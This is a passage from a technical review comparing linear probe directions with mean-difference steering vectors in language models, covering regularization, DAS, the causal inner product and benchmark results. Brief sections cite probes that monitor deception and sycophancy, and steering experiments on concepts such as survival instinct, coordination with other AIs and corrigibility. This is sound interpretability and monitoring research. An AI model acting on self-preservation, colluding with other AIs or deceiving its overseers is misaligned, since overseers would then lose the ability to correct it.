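Haufe and colleagues tested the conversion on simulated recordings from 64 electrodes, in which the signal made up 10% of the data, a distractor 60% and noise 30%. The weights of an unregularized classifier correlated only 0.44 with the true pattern. After conversion, the correlation was between 0.96 and 0.99 for every classifier they tried.

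They also applied it to a real recording of brain rhythms from 59 electrodes. Electrical activity from a single source in the brain spreads over the scalp in a predictable way, so a genuine pattern should match the spread from one source. For the five strongest rhythms, the patterns had correlations of 0.96 to 0.98 with the best-fitting source, compared with 0.27 to 0.56 for the filters.

If a researcher has a probe and wants a vector to add to the activations, the covariance between the probe's scores and the activations is a better candidate than the probe's weights. But for a probe fitted by ordinary least squares to a binary label, this covariance just gives the mean difference between the two classes, which can be computed without training a probe. Using the covariance also doesn't remove confounds, because, as Haufe and colleagues point out, the resulting pattern includes any process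 correlated with the one under study. For example, if most of the positive reviews in a sentiment dataset are about comedies, the mean difference will contain a comedy component.

The algebra also doesn't prove that D is the best vector to add, because it describes the data, not the later layers. Those layers may also have to separate sentiment from intensity, and may have learned to read sentiment along something like w. If so, adding w would have more effect than adding a vector of the same length along D. In the example, a step of length 1 along w raises the score w·h by 1.35, while a step of the same length along D raises it by 1. The argument for D is that it reproduces a difference that occurs between real inputs and leaves the other coordinates at ordinary values. Which matters more is an empirical question, and in Sadeghi and Becker's comparisons, steering worked better with directions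 closer to D.

### Regression probes and quiet directions

The discriminant's tilt is useful because it cancels real variation. Noise can also tilt a probe fit to a limited number of examples, most strongly along directions in which the activations hardly vary.

Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, analyze this for regression probes, which predict a number such as a year. Ordinary least squares (OLS) chooses the weights that minimize the sum of squared prediction errors. Ridge regression adds a penalty, λ times the squared length of the weight vector, which favors small weights. The analysis uses the principal components of the activations, a set of perpendicular axes along which the coordinates are uncorrelated. The fitting problem then splits into one separate problem per axis, and the solution for each is

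weight = covariance / (variance + λ/n)

Here n is the number of examples, the covariance is between the activation's coordinate on that axis and the target, and the variance is that of the coordinate. Setting λ = 0 gives the OLS weight.

In a finite sample, even an axis unrelated to the target will have some covariance with it. If the activations have standard deviation σ along the axis and the target has standard deviation 1, the covariance over n examples will typically be about σ/√n. OLS divides this by σ², which gives a weight of about 1/(σ√n), so the less the activations vary along the axis, the larger its weight. With 8,000 examples, an unrelated axis with σ = 1 gets a weight of about 0.011, and one with σ = 0.001 gets about 11. A ridge penalty of λ = 10,000 adds λ/n = 1.25 to the divisor, which reduces the second axis's weight to about 0.00001.

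These large weights have little effect on the predictions because they multiply very small numbers. In both OLS cases, the irrelevant axis contributes about 0.011 to a typical prediction. But as a direction in activation space, the weight vector points mostly along axes where the activations barely vary.

Statisticians have known since the 1970s that OLS is unstable in this way, and they recommend ridge regression because it predicts new data better. Emneby and colleagues instead ask whether editing the activation along the fitted direction changes the model's output. A probe can predict new data well and still fail that test, because a low-variance axis may have a real and repeatable covariance with the target even if the model doesn't use that axis.

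Vision research may offer a parallel. *A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control*, by Wang, Prince and colleagues, discusses some models that predict neurons' responses to natural images well but fail when researchers use them to design images that drive those neurons. These models tend to produce very fine-grained changes to the image. Natural images vary relatively little at that scale, so the models may be relying on the equivalent of a quiet axis.

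### Distributed Alignment Search

Emneby and colleagues judge whether a probe has found the right direction by comparing it with one selected purely for its effect on the output. They find this second direction with Distributed Alignment Search (DAS), a method from *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*. DAS starts from a hypothesis about a variable the model computes. The hypothesis predicts what the output should be after an interchange intervention, which replaces the variable's value with its value from another input. DAS then uses gradient descent to look for a rotation of the activation space after which swapping one or a few coordinates between inputs changes the output as predicted. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes the result as a division of the activation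 into perpendicular subspaces, one for each variable and one for activity that doesn't affect the behavior.

A small network from the original paper shows why the rotation matters. It receives two inputs, each 0 or 1, and outputs "true" if both are 1. Its two hidden units contain the inputs rotated by 20 degrees, and the output is "true" if the units sum to more than 1.8. Take (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source. Replacing the base's first input with the source's should make the output true. Swapping the first hidden unit instead gives a sum of about 1.54, so the output stays false. Undoing the rotation, swapping the first coordinate and rotating back gives a sum of 1.88, so the output is true. This works because the first input corresponds to a direction across both hidden units, not to either unit alone.

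Distributed alignment search (DAS) optimizes a direction for intervening on a variable, without measuring how well that direction predicts the variable. Training a probe optimizes for prediction instead, so the angle between the two directions shows how far these goals diverge in a particular model.

### Testing regression probes by intervention

Emneby and colleagues ran this comparison in two settings. One is a four-layer transformer that other researchers had trained on sequences from a hidden Markov model, a random process whose hidden state, here one of three, changes from step to step and influences which symbol appears. Predicting the next symbol as well as possible requires tracking the probability of each hidden state given the symbols so far. These three probabilities are called the belief, and from any belief one can calculate exactly what the network should predict next. The probe's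 target is the belief, and the data are all possible sequences of one to eight symbols, weighted by their probability, so there is no sampling noise.

The other setting uses Llama-2-7B and the birth years of 8,000 people born between 1900 and 1999. The prompt is a name followed by "was born in 19", so the model's next token gives the decade. The probe predicts the year from the activation at the last token of the name in layer 8, where interventions worked best. Earlier research had found directions that change the years this model gives, so if a probe's direction has no effect, the problem is with the probe.

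Each direction has two error measures. Probe loss is the mean squared error of the probe's predictions. Intervention loss is the mean squared difference between the output after an edit and the output the edit should produce. For the Markov network, the edit moves the activation within the plane spanned by the probe's weight vectors until the probe's output matches a chosen belief. For Llama, the edit is an interchange intervention, which replaces the base input's activation along a single direction with the source input's. If the base is a person born in the 1920s and the source is one born in the 1980s, the predicted decade should change to the 1980s.

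The ridge probe in the table uses the λ that gave the lowest intervention loss. Variance measures how much the activations vary along the direction.

| Setting | Direction | Probe loss | Intervention loss | Variance | Angle to DAS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Markov network | OLS | 0.000095 | 0.214 | 0.000000012 | 89.8° |
| | Ridge | 0.0040 | 0.0020 | 5.1 | 28.9° |
| | DAS | 0.0032 | 0.0019 | 9.7 | 0° |
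| Llama-2-7B | OLS | 0.067 | 13.7 | 0.021 | 84.7° |
| | Ridge | 0.25 | 7.1 | 3.8 | 26.3° |
| | DAS | 0.69 | 6.4 | 8.3 | 0° |

In both settings, the OLS probe predicts best but is useless for intervention. Its intervention loss of 13.7 in Llama is the same as with no edit. Its direction is nearly perpendicular to the one DAS found. The ridge direction is much closer to the DAS direction, although each candidate ridge probe was trained only to predict. In Llama, the direction that controls the output best predicts poorly. Its probe loss is 0.69, and because birth years are scaled to have a variance of 1, it accounts for only 31% of their variation.

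Testing on held-out examples would have exposed the OLS probe in Llama. With a fifth of the people held out, its loss rose from 0.05 on the training data to 0.38 on the new people, while the ridge probe's loss hardly changed (0.27 to 0.28). The rise is unsurprising because, with 4,096 weights and 8,000 examples, OLS could account for about half of the variance in a target of pure noise. In the Markov network, a held-out test would have been misleading. The OLS probe had a lower loss than the ridge probe on held-out sequences (0.00043 compared with 0.0049) but still had no effect on the output.

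Emneby and colleagues also checked where the OLS probes' weight lies. In Llama, 3,976 of the 4,096 principal components had a covariance with birth year within three standard errors of zero, about what unrelated axes would show. Swapping the OLS probe's most heavily weighted components barely changed the output. Since a combination of them could still matter, the researchers reran DAS on only the 100 components with the largest OLS weights and found no direction with a real effect. These components hold only 35% of the probe's squared weight, so the test doesn't cover most of the vector.

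In the Markov network, a single component holds over 91% of the squared weight, and its variance is about 10⁻¹⁸, small enough to be rounding error. This setting shows that a probe can go wrong even without sampling noise, but it may be a poor guide to how often this happens in larger models.

### How much regularization

*Pretty Linear Liars* recommends fitting regression probes with many values of λ and keeping the one that works best in interventions. Haufe and colleagues warn that regularization doesn't make filters interpretable, but in their simulation, a penalty on the squared weights did raise the correlation with the true pattern from 0.44 to 0.76. This was still well short of what the conversion achieved.

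As the ridge penalty λ grows, it outweighs the variance in the formula's divisor, and the weights become proportional to the covariances with the target. For a least-squares probe, that vector of covariances is the pattern, so more regularization turns the probe's weights, the filter, toward the pattern. Haufe and colleagues set the penalty by predictive accuracy, which favors a good filter, whereas Emneby and colleagues set it by the effect of interventions.

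They also found that one can regularize too much. In Llama, the ridge direction turned toward the DAS direction as λ increased, and then away from it. A possible reason is noise from the top principal component. Its variance is 25,570, so sampling error alone would typically give it a covariance of about 1.8 with birth year. A direction with the variance of the best ridge probe (3.83) can't have a covariance above 1.96, even if it predicts the year perfectly. With a very large λ, an irrelevant axis could therefore get as much weight as the signal. The best ridge probe mostly ignores the top component, so variance alone doesn't determine its direction.

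These experiments give much stronger evidence for avoiding unregularized regression probes than for trusting regularized ones. The theory shows only that OLS tends to favor quiet axes, and the success of ridge was shown only in one toy network and for one attribute in one language model. Even there, control was partial, since an intervention loss of 7.1 corresponds to a typical error of about 2.7 decades, compared with 3.7 without any edit. Except in the held-out checks, the directions were fitted and evaluated on the same data, which probably inflates the results, especially for DAS.

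The derivation also doesn't cover classifiers fitted by logistic regression, which most probes are. The Llama results may not hold for strong steering either, because the interchange interventions move the activation only a very short distance along the OLS direction, and someone who steers can choose a much larger multiple. The OLS direction is 84.7 degrees from the DAS direction but still has a small component along it (about 9% of its length), so a strong enough push might change the predicted decade, along with much else.

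### The causal inner product

Both accounts so far start from the statistics of the activations. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, instead start from how a model turns its last activation into a word. According to *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), a substantial fraction of papers justify probes or steering vectors by simply assuming that concepts are linear. Park and colleagues instead define what it means to measure a concept linearly and, separately, what it means to change it linearly, then work out how the two are related.

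A language model stores an output vector u for every word in its vocabulary. Given the final activation h, the probability of a word is proportional to exp(h·u). The log odds of "queen" against "king" are therefore

h·(u_queen − u_king)

Suppose the word vector differences queen − king, woman − man and so on all point in the same direction, r. The dot product of r with any activation then gives the log odds of the first word over the second in each pair, up to a positive factor, which makes r an ideal probe direction for the concept male/female. Because r comes from the word vectors alone, it can't pick up correlates of the concept as a trained probe might, for instance if French texts in the probe's training data were more often about men.

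A steering vector v for male/female should raise these log odds without affecting concepts that can vary independently of it, such as whether the word is capitalized. If r′ is the measuring direction for capitalization, this means

v·r > 0 and v·r′ = 0

So the steering vector has to be perpendicular to the measuring directions of the other concepts, but it need not be parallel to its own. Suppose r = (1, 0) measures male/female and r′ = (0.6, 0.8) measures capitalization. Adding r raises the male/female log odds by 1 but also raises the capitalization log odds by 0.6. Adding v = (1, −0.75) instead raises the male/female log odds by 1 and leaves the capitalization log odds unchanged.

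Park and colleagues connect the two vectors through what they call a causal inner product. An inner product is a rule for multiplying two vectors to get a number, and it determines which vectors count as perpendicular. The ordinary dot product is one choice, and any suitable matrix M gives another, rᵀMr′. Training doesn't favor the dot product. One can stretch and shear the word vectors and apply a compensating transformation to the activations, and every probability stays the same while the angles between concepts change. A causal inner product is one under which concepts that can vary independently are perpendicular. Given such an M, the steering vector is

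v = Mr

To estimate M, Park and colleagues assume that the values of independent concepts are uncorrelated across the words in the vocabulary. For example, a French word is about as likely as any other word to refer to a woman. This assumption narrows down M but doesn't determine it, so they choose the simplest option, the inverse of the covariance matrix of the word vectors.

They tested this on LLaMA-2-7B with 27 concepts, such as male/female, singular/plural and French/Spanish. For all but thing/part, the differences between word pairs lined up with a common direction much better than the differences between random pairs. The French/Spanish direction, computed from word pairs, also separated French from Spanish Wikipedia passages, but the male/female direction didn't. When they added the steering vector they had calculated for male/female to the activation for "Long live the", "queen"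 became the most likely next word and "king" dropped out of the top five. The odds of capitalized "King" against lowercase "king" stayed about the same.

This is the most direct link between reading and writing directions in the literature, but it rests on strong assumptions. It requires that the output word reveal the value of each concept, and that every concept have enough others that can vary independently to span the whole space. The theory covers only the final activation, whereas researchers usually steer at intermediate layers, where an edit passes through many nonlinear computations before it reaches the output. It also starts from an ideal measuring direction, so applying M to a trained probe's weights is not guaranteed to give the corresponding writing direction.

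The near-perpendicular concepts are weaker evidence than they seem. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* reports that the orthogonality observed by Park and colleagues occurs practically everywhere, even where it shouldn't. *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (2025) raises the possibility that related concepts overlap because their meanings do, in which case forcing them to be perpendicular could distort them. Neither objection applies directly to the steering results.

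The formula also differs from that of Haufe and colleagues, who multiply the probe's weights by the covariance of the activations instead of the inverse covariance of the word vectors. The two formulas give the same direction for every concept only if those matrices are proportional, which neither theory implies. Their pattern is meant to show how a concept appears in the data, including its correlates, while the causal inner product is meant to isolate the concept from others in the output.

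### Interference between overlapping features

At intermediate layers there are no word vectors to start from, and researchers usually picture the activation as a sum of feature directions:

h = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + …

Here vᵢ is the direction the model adds for feature i, and aᵢ is the feature's strength. Adding vᵢ changes only aᵢ, so vᵢ is by definition the writing direction. It is also a good reading direction if the features are nearly perpendicular, because then vᵢ·h is close to aᵢ. If they overlap, vᵢ·h also depends on the strengths of other active features.

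The earlier numbers also work here, with their roles reversed. Let the writing directions be v₁ = (1, 0) and v₂ = (0.6, 0.8). Reading feature 1 with v₁ gives a₁ + 0.6a₂. The direction w₁ = (1, −0.75) is perpendicular to v₂ and reads a₁ exactly. But adding w₁ to an activation raises a₁ by 1.56 and lowers a₂ by 0.94, so steering with this probe has a large side effect on feature 2. This matches the two-dimensional example, with a second feature replacing the correlated noise.

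With more features than dimensions, no reading direction can be perpendicular to all the other features' directions. For example, if we add a third feature, v₃ = (0, 1), w₁ still reads feature 1 correctly when only features 1 and 2 are active. When only features 1 and 3 are active, w₁ gives a₁ − 0.75a₃ instead of a₁, and the correct reading direction is (1, 0). *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (2026) makes the same point about sparse autoencoders, whose encoder reads features and whose decoder writes them. Different sets of active features need different encoders, and a single fixed encoder can only approximate them all. A probe direction is likewise a compromise that depends on which features tend to occur together in its training data, while v₁ stays the same.

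Reading is still possible despite this. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) distinguishes the claim that features are stored linearly from the claim that they can be read linearly, and proves that even if both hold, the number of features can grow exponentially with the number of neurons.

Interference may also affect what happens after an edit. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) argues that a network that computes with overlapping features has to correct for the small false activations they cause in one another, which requires it to respond differently to feature directions than to other directions. If later layers suppress small changes that don't match a feature, they could remove part of a change along w₁ before it reaches the output, while a change along v₁ would still reach it.

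All of this assumes that each concept has one writing direction. Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, describe how a transformer could end up with several. A layer might copy information about the previous token into the current one, multiplying it by a matrix A to keep the two distinct. If v is the direction for toxic content, the current token's activation can then contain v when the token itself is toxic and Av when the previous one is. Wattenberg and Viégas call such duplicates echo features.

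A researcher who trains a toxicity probe on the last token of each prompt, often a harmless function word, would find Av. The probe could be very accurate, but subtracting Av might achieve little because the toxicity of the next word may depend more on v. The best edit would subtract a combination of the two, c₁v + c₂Av. Since c₁ and c₂ can't be worked out from the probe's accuracy, finding them would take steering experiments. Wattenberg and Viégas present this mechanism as plausible but not yet confirmed in a real model.

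## How well probe directions steer

To test directly how well a probe direction steers, researchers steer the same model with it and with the mean difference, then compare the effects. In comparisons since 2023, the mean difference has usually steered better. The size of its advantage depends on the concept and on how researchers match the steering strength of the two vectors.

### Truthfulness and 500 other concepts

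Li and colleagues tried three directions for making a model's answers more truthful: the weights of a logistic regression probe, the mean difference, and a direction that needs no labels. The mean difference worked best by a clear margin, according to the summary in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026). *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) compared the same kinds of direction on true and false statements. The mean difference had the largest effect as a steering vector, even though as a classifier it did worse than logistic regression in Llama-2-7B and about as well in the 13B and 70B versions.

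To measure this effect, Marks and Tegmark asked the model to judge statements and recorded the probability of "TRUE" minus the probability of "FALSE". They averaged this difference over false statements, over true statements, and over false statements under steering. The normalized indirect effect is then

(steered false − false) / (true − false)

A value of 0 means steering changed nothing, and 1 means the model rated the false statements as highly as it normally rates true ones.

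In *AXBENCH*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) extended the comparison from truthfulness to 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, taken from descriptions of sparse autoencoder features. For each concept, they fitted directions to 72 responses that contain it and 72 that don't, at two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. GPT-4o-mini wrote the responses with the concept and the Gemma model wrote the others, so authorship is perfectly confounded with the concept in the training data. The detection test is harder than the training data because it includes texts that use a related word in a different sense.

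To test steering, Wu and colleagues added each vector while the model answered ordinary instructions. A language model rated each response 0, 1 or 2 for whether it contained the concept, whether it addressed the instruction, and whether it was fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so one low rating reduces it sharply. For each method and concept, the researchers chose the best of 14 strengths on half of the instructions and scored it on the other half.

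| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mean difference | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Autoencoder feature, chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Autoencoder feature, chosen by its AUROC | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| ReFT-r1 (one vector trained for both tasks) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |

The probe and the mean difference are statistically tied at detection, but the mean difference scores more than twice as high at steering. A classifier that only counts words reaches a detection AUROC of 0.914, which makes the tie less impressive. Similarly, choosing the autoencoder feature with the best AUROC greatly improves detection but makes steering slightly worse.

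Wu and colleagues' ReFT-r1 method is the exception. It trains a single vector so that adding it, in proportion to its own detection scores, makes responses containing the concept more likely. The resulting vector detects the concept about as well as the probe does and steers more than five times as well. A single direction can therefore both detect and steer, but ordinary probe training doesn't optimize for steering.

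Prompting scored higher than every steering vector. Wu and colleagues had a language model write a prompt for each concept and placed that prompt before the instruction. This method scored almost four times as high as steering with the mean difference. In this benchmark, a steering vector of either kind was a poor choice for someone who only wants to change the output of a model that follows prompts.

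### Comparing directions at a fixed side effect

One vector can seem to steer better than another just because researchers applied it at a higher strength. Stronger steering also does more damage. In AxBench, raising the strength lowered the instruction-following ratings for every method. A fair comparison therefore needs some way to equalize the strength across vectors.

Marks and Tegmark scaled each direction so that one step closes the gap between the two classes' average scores, and Bajwa and Poesio reuse this scaling. This calibration favors the mean difference, because the step along a probe direction is only the projection of the mean difference onto that direction, which gets shorter as the angle between the two grows. In the two-dimensional example, with mean difference D = (2, 0) and probe direction w = (1, −0.9), the step along w has a length of 1.49, compared with 2 for D.

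Sadeghi and Becker compare steering vectors at the same side effect, measured as the average KL divergence on 200 neutral sentences. Suppose vector A raises the log odds of a positive review by 0.6 with a side effect of 0.004, and vector B raises them by 0.4 with a side effect of 0.001. For small pushes, the side effect grows with the square of the strength. Halving A's strength therefore reduces its side effect to 0.001, the same as B's, but also reduces its benefit to about 0.3, so B is the better vector at that side effect.

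Sadeghi and Becker also compare a range of directions given by (S + λI)⁻¹D, which approach the direction of the mean difference D as λ grows. They express λ in units of τ, the average within-class variance per coordinate, because this variance is about 0.01 in their Llama model and several thousand in Gemma. They test 13 values from 0.001τ to 1,000τ, plus D itself. Because S has no inverse here, the smallest values of λ give the part of D that lies outside all the variation seen within the classes, not the true discriminant.

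The experiments used Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B, at a layer slightly before the middle of each model. The truthfulness data came from TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions with true answers and tempting false ones. Each input is a question followed by an answer, and the probe scores the last token. The steering effect is the change in the log-probability of the true answer minus that of the most likely false one.

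The sentiment probe scores the last token of a Yelp review's first 120 words. To measure steering, Sadeghi and Becker gave the model the first 24 words of a review followed by "Overall, the experience was". They recorded the change in the log odds of positive next words, such as "great", against negative ones, such as "terrible".

The directions were computed from half of the questions and reviews and tested on the rest. In each case, the allowed side effect was the one D produces when the added vector is a tenth as long as the activation, or a hundredth as long in Gemma. These limits ranged from 0.0013 to 0.0028, so the steering was gentle.

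### Probing and steering peak at different directions

In all six combinations of model and concept, detection was best near λ = τ, with an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, and fell to between 0.60 and 0.89 at the mean difference. Steering was strongest between 10τ and 316τ, much closer to the mean difference. The table's λ ranges cover the directions within one standard error of the best. The last two columns give the steering effect at λ = τ as a share of the mean difference's effect. The final column comes from a control experiment in which the probe and the steering used the same form of text.

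| Concept | Model | Best AUROC | λ for best probing | λ for best steering | Effect at λ = τ | Effect at λ = τ, matched texts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Truthfulness | Llama | 0.960 | τ to 3τ | 316τ | 21% | 29% |
| | Qwen | 0.961 | τ | 100τ to 316τ | 25% | 19% |
| | Gemma | 0.968 | 0.3τ to τ | 32τ | 64% | 130% |
| Sentiment | Llama | 0.981 | 3τ | 32τ | 76% | 22% |
| | Qwen | 0.966 | 3τ | 32τ | 79% | 34% |
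| | Gemma | 0.978 | τ | 10τ to 32τ | 100% | 54% |

For truthfulness, the best probe had 21% to 64% of the mean difference's effect, and no direction beat the mean difference by more than 9.6%. For sentiment, the best probe had 0.99 to 1.11 times the mean difference's effect. A direction between the two steered 27% to 56% more strongly than the mean difference when Sadeghi and Becker chose λ on half of the test reviews and measured the effect on the other half.

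Gemma's mean difference vector steers both truthfulness and sentiment, even though it detects them poorly. Its AUROC is only 0.60 for truthfulness and 0.63 for sentiment, so anyone who screened candidate vectors by detection would discard it.

The angle between the probe direction and D accounts for much of the probe's weakness. If the behavior responds only to the part of the push along D, the probe's effect relative to D's should equal the cosine between the two directions, multiplied by how much harder one can push along the probe direction for the same side effect. The cosines were 0.25 to 0.46, and one could push only 1.3 to 1.5 times as hard, which doesn't make up for the angle. Across the 14 directions, the predicted and measured effects had correlations of 0.91 to 1.00.

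The prediction was too low for some sentiment directions. At λ = 100τ, the predicted effect was 1.12 times that of the mean difference in Llama and 1.19 times in Qwen, but the measured effects were 1.29 and 1.51 times. So for sentiment, part of the vector perpendicular to D also changes the output in the intended direction.

### How stable the result is

The probe steers sentiment nearly as well as the mean difference, but this depends heavily on the texts used to compute the directions. In the main experiment, those texts are reviews of up to 120 words, while the steered prompt contains 24 words and an unfinished sentence. In the control, Sadeghi and Becker computed the directions from the steering prompts themselves, at the token where steering starts. The effect of the λ = τ direction then fell from 76–100% of the mean difference's effect to 22–54%. This overstates the loss for Llama because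 its best probe had moved to λ = 32τ. The advantage of intermediate directions disappeared in Llama and Gemma and shrank in Qwen.

For truthfulness, the control removed an instruction from the steering prompts. Gemma's λ = τ direction then steered better than the mean difference, but only because the mean difference's effect fell by two thirds, from 0.56 to 0.19. The probe's effect also fell, from about 0.36 to 0.25. Even so, in all six matched comparisons, the best steering directions were closer to the mean difference than the best probes were.

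In a sweep over ten layers per model, the same ordering held for 59 of 60 combinations, although the best ranges for probing and steering overlapped in four of the 59. The exception was an early Llama layer where the mean difference didn't steer toward truthfulness at all. Varying the allowed side effect from a quarter to four times its original value didn't change the pattern.

The sweep also shows that a probe's accuracy is a poor guide to which layer to steer. From layer 10 to layer 28 of Llama's 32 layers, the best AUROC for truthfulness barely changed, going from 0.946 to 0.937. But the effect of steering along the mean difference on the answers fell from 0.455 to 0.011, even though the allowed side effect was larger at layer 28.

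These effects are shifts in probability and may not change the model's answer. Sadeghi and Becker therefore also steered three models toward "unknown" on 4,000 factual questions and counted how often the models switched to "I don't know". They computed the mean difference between questions the model never answered correctly in six attempts and questions it answered correctly at least once. Among wrong answers that the model didn't repeat consistently, steering along this vector raised abstentions by 44 percentage points in Llama, 30 in Qwen and 18 in Gemma. The probe direction raised them by 32, 28 and 18 points, and a random direction with the same side effect by 7, 9 and 1. The best probes for this concept had a λ of 3τ to 32τ, so they were already closer to the mean difference than the truthfulness probes were.

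### Moving directions between models

Different models have activations of different lengths and with different coordinates, so a direction from one model can't be used in another without a translation. Sadeghi and Becker fitted a linear map M from the activations of model A to those of model B, and another map M′ in the reverse direction, using neutral text. A steering vector v is a change in activation, so its counterpart in B is

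Mv

A probe, by contrast, has to give the same score to corresponding activations. Since h_A ≈ M′h_B plus a constant, its score w·h_A becomes (M′ᵀw)·h_B plus a constant, and its counterpart in B is

M′ᵀw

Sadeghi and Becker translated Gemma's mean difference into Llama and Qwen in two ways. It hardly steered either model when they translated it as if it were a probe, but it had 62% to 81% of the effect of those models' own vectors when they translated it as a steering vector.

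Probes transferred between models better than steering vectors did. Across six ordered pairs of models and two concepts, translated probes kept 81% to 91% of the target probe's AUROC above 0.5. Translated steering vectors, computed as mean differences, had 44% to 93% of the target's steering effect. The percentage was lower for the steering vector than for the probe in 11 of 12 cases. Some of this gap comes from using AUROC, because a probe with an AUROC near 1 can lose a third of its separation between the classes and still keep about 85% of its AUROC above 0.5. When probes are measured by separation instead, they transferred better in nine of the 12 cases.

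The maps were also less accurate on the texts about truthfulness and sentiment than on neutral text, which may explain part of the lost steering effect. Nine of the 12 cases were inconclusive by the categories Sadeghi and Becker had fixed in advance. The result is a reason to retest a translated steering vector even if the translated probe still detects the concept well.

### Trained probes and other behaviors

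The probes in this comparison come from a formula, and Sadeghi and Becker caution that logistic regression can find a different direction when there are fewer examples than coordinates. Bajwa and Poesio used trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B for three behaviors: deception, awareness that a situation is high-stakes, and sycophancy (here, agreeing with a user's false claim). They asked the model whether a transcript showed the behavior and measured steering with the normalized indirect effect.

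For deception and high stakes, logistic regression detected the concept best on new kinds of data, but the mean difference steered best. On real conversations labeled by their stakes, logistic regression had an AUROC of 0.774, versus 0.737 for the mean difference. At twice the calibrated strength, the mean difference had an indirect effect of 1.34, versus 0.32 for logistic regression. The true steering gap is probably smaller, because the calibration gives logistic regression a shorter vector and Bajwa and Poesio chose the layers by how well the mean difference performed there.

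For sycophancy, a trained probe steered best. The replies in this dataset follow a template and differ mainly in the final word, which either repeats the user's claim or corrects it. Bajwa and Poesio computed the mean difference from all the tokens in a reply, most of which carry no information about sycophancy. The trained probe learned which tokens to weight, and in one example it put 38% of its weight on the token containing the answer. A mean difference from the last token alone detected sycophancy best, with an AUROC of 0.879 on new data, but they didn't steer with it. The trained probe may therefore have steered better than the mean difference because of which tokens went into each direction, rather than because trained probes are better for steering.

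Even the better vectors often changed only how the model judged a transcript. On the real conversations, steering with the mean difference shifted that judgment by more than the full gap between low and high stakes. When the model wrote its own replies under the same steering, a judge's rating of how strongly they showed the behavior rose only from 1.67 to 2.38 on a 1-to-10 scale.

### When probe directions steer well

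In *Aggregate and conquer*, Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025) use the same vectors to monitor and steer a model. At each layer, they train a nonlinear predictor of the concept and calculate how its output responds to small changes in the activation. They use the direction that most influences the prediction as the concept vector. For detection, they combine the scores from all layers. This method identified hallucinated answers in one benchmark with 93.8% accuracy, compared with 65.2% for GPT-4o. For steering, they add each layer's vector to that layer's activations.

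In one test, Beaglehole and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B to restate Python programs and steered them to write JavaScript instead. Vectors from linear regression, logistic regression and the nonlinear predictor all produced better translations than the mean difference, as rated by GPT-4o. For steering between human languages, all the methods worked about equally well.

Two features of this experiment may favor probes. The training prompts asked the model either to translate into the target language or to return to the original one, so the classes differed in what the model was about to write. A probe trained on such prompts may pick up information the model needs to choose its next words. The researchers also tuned the strength without holding the side effect constant, so a comparison under Sadeghi and Becker's rules might give a different result.

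Beaglehole and colleagues find it surprising that detection vectors succeed at steering. Telling English from Chinese is easy because the characters differ, and there is no obvious reason why a direction that does so should also make a model translate. They describe the link between detection and steering as an open problem.

In other cases, the probe direction steers well because it is nearly the same vector as the mean difference. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues, 2026) trained logistic regression probes for honesty and compassion on Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3.6-27B. It gave the models system prompts that called for dishonest or dismissive replies and used the probe directions to counteract them. In Llama, adding the honesty direction raised the average honesty rating from 24 to 75 out of 100, compared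 with 93 under an honest prompt. Adding the compassion direction raised the average compassion rating from 25 to 78, compared with 81 under a compassionate prompt.

The average cosine between the probe and the mean difference was 0.99 for compassion in Llama, 0.98 for compassion in Qwen and 0.94 for honesty in Llama. Because the two directions are so similar, these results are weak evidence about whether a probe that differed more from the mean difference would steer well. Honesty in Qwen is a better test because the cosine was 0.80, an angle of about 37 degrees. Steering worked there too, but Herbster and colleagues didn't compare it with steering along the mean difference.

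They attribute the lower cosine to overlap between the honest and dishonest activations, which makes the probe rotate away from the mean difference to reduce its errors. When the classes are far apart, rotating reduces errors less. Regularization can also keep the probe close to the mean difference. When all weights are zero and the classes are equally large, logistic regression predicts 0.5 for every example, and the gradient of its loss lies exactly along the mean difference. A strong penalty on the weights keeps the probe near that direction. Sadeghi and Becker's best truthfulness and sentiment probes had rotated much further, with cosines of roughly 0.25 to 0.46 at λ = τ.

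Cleaning the activations before training can also help. *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) breaks each activation into autoencoder features and keeps those whose average strength differs most between the classes. It then rebuilds the activations from these features, adds back the part the autoencoder couldn't reconstruct, and computes the probe and the mean difference from the result.

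The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B. The success rate is the increase in the share of 50 test prompts that got the desired kind of response. The denoised columns use the best of four settings for the number of features.

| Concept | Probe | Denoised probe | Mean difference | Denoised mean difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coordination with other AIs | 24% | 12% | 38% | 46% |
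| Refusal | 32% | 34% | 34% | 32% |
| Sycophancy | 16% | 20% | 16% | 26% |
| Survival instinct | 10% | 16% | 14% | 22% |
| Preference for immediate reward | 8% | 16% | 2% | 10% |
| Corrigibility (accepting correction) | 14% | 12% | 14% | 18% |

Denoising improved the probe on four concepts and hurt it on two. The denoised mean difference was still better than the denoised probe on four of the six. The probe's gains are small, since two percentage points correspond to a single prompt, and choosing the best of four settings inflates them.

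Still, it is plausible that denoising helps. In the two-dimensional example, the second coordinate has the same average in both classes, and the probe uses it only to cancel variation in the first. A filter that keeps only features whose averages differ between the classes would remove the second coordinate, leaving a probe that points along the mean difference. Zhao and colleagues don't report the angles between their vectors, so it isn't clear whether this happened.

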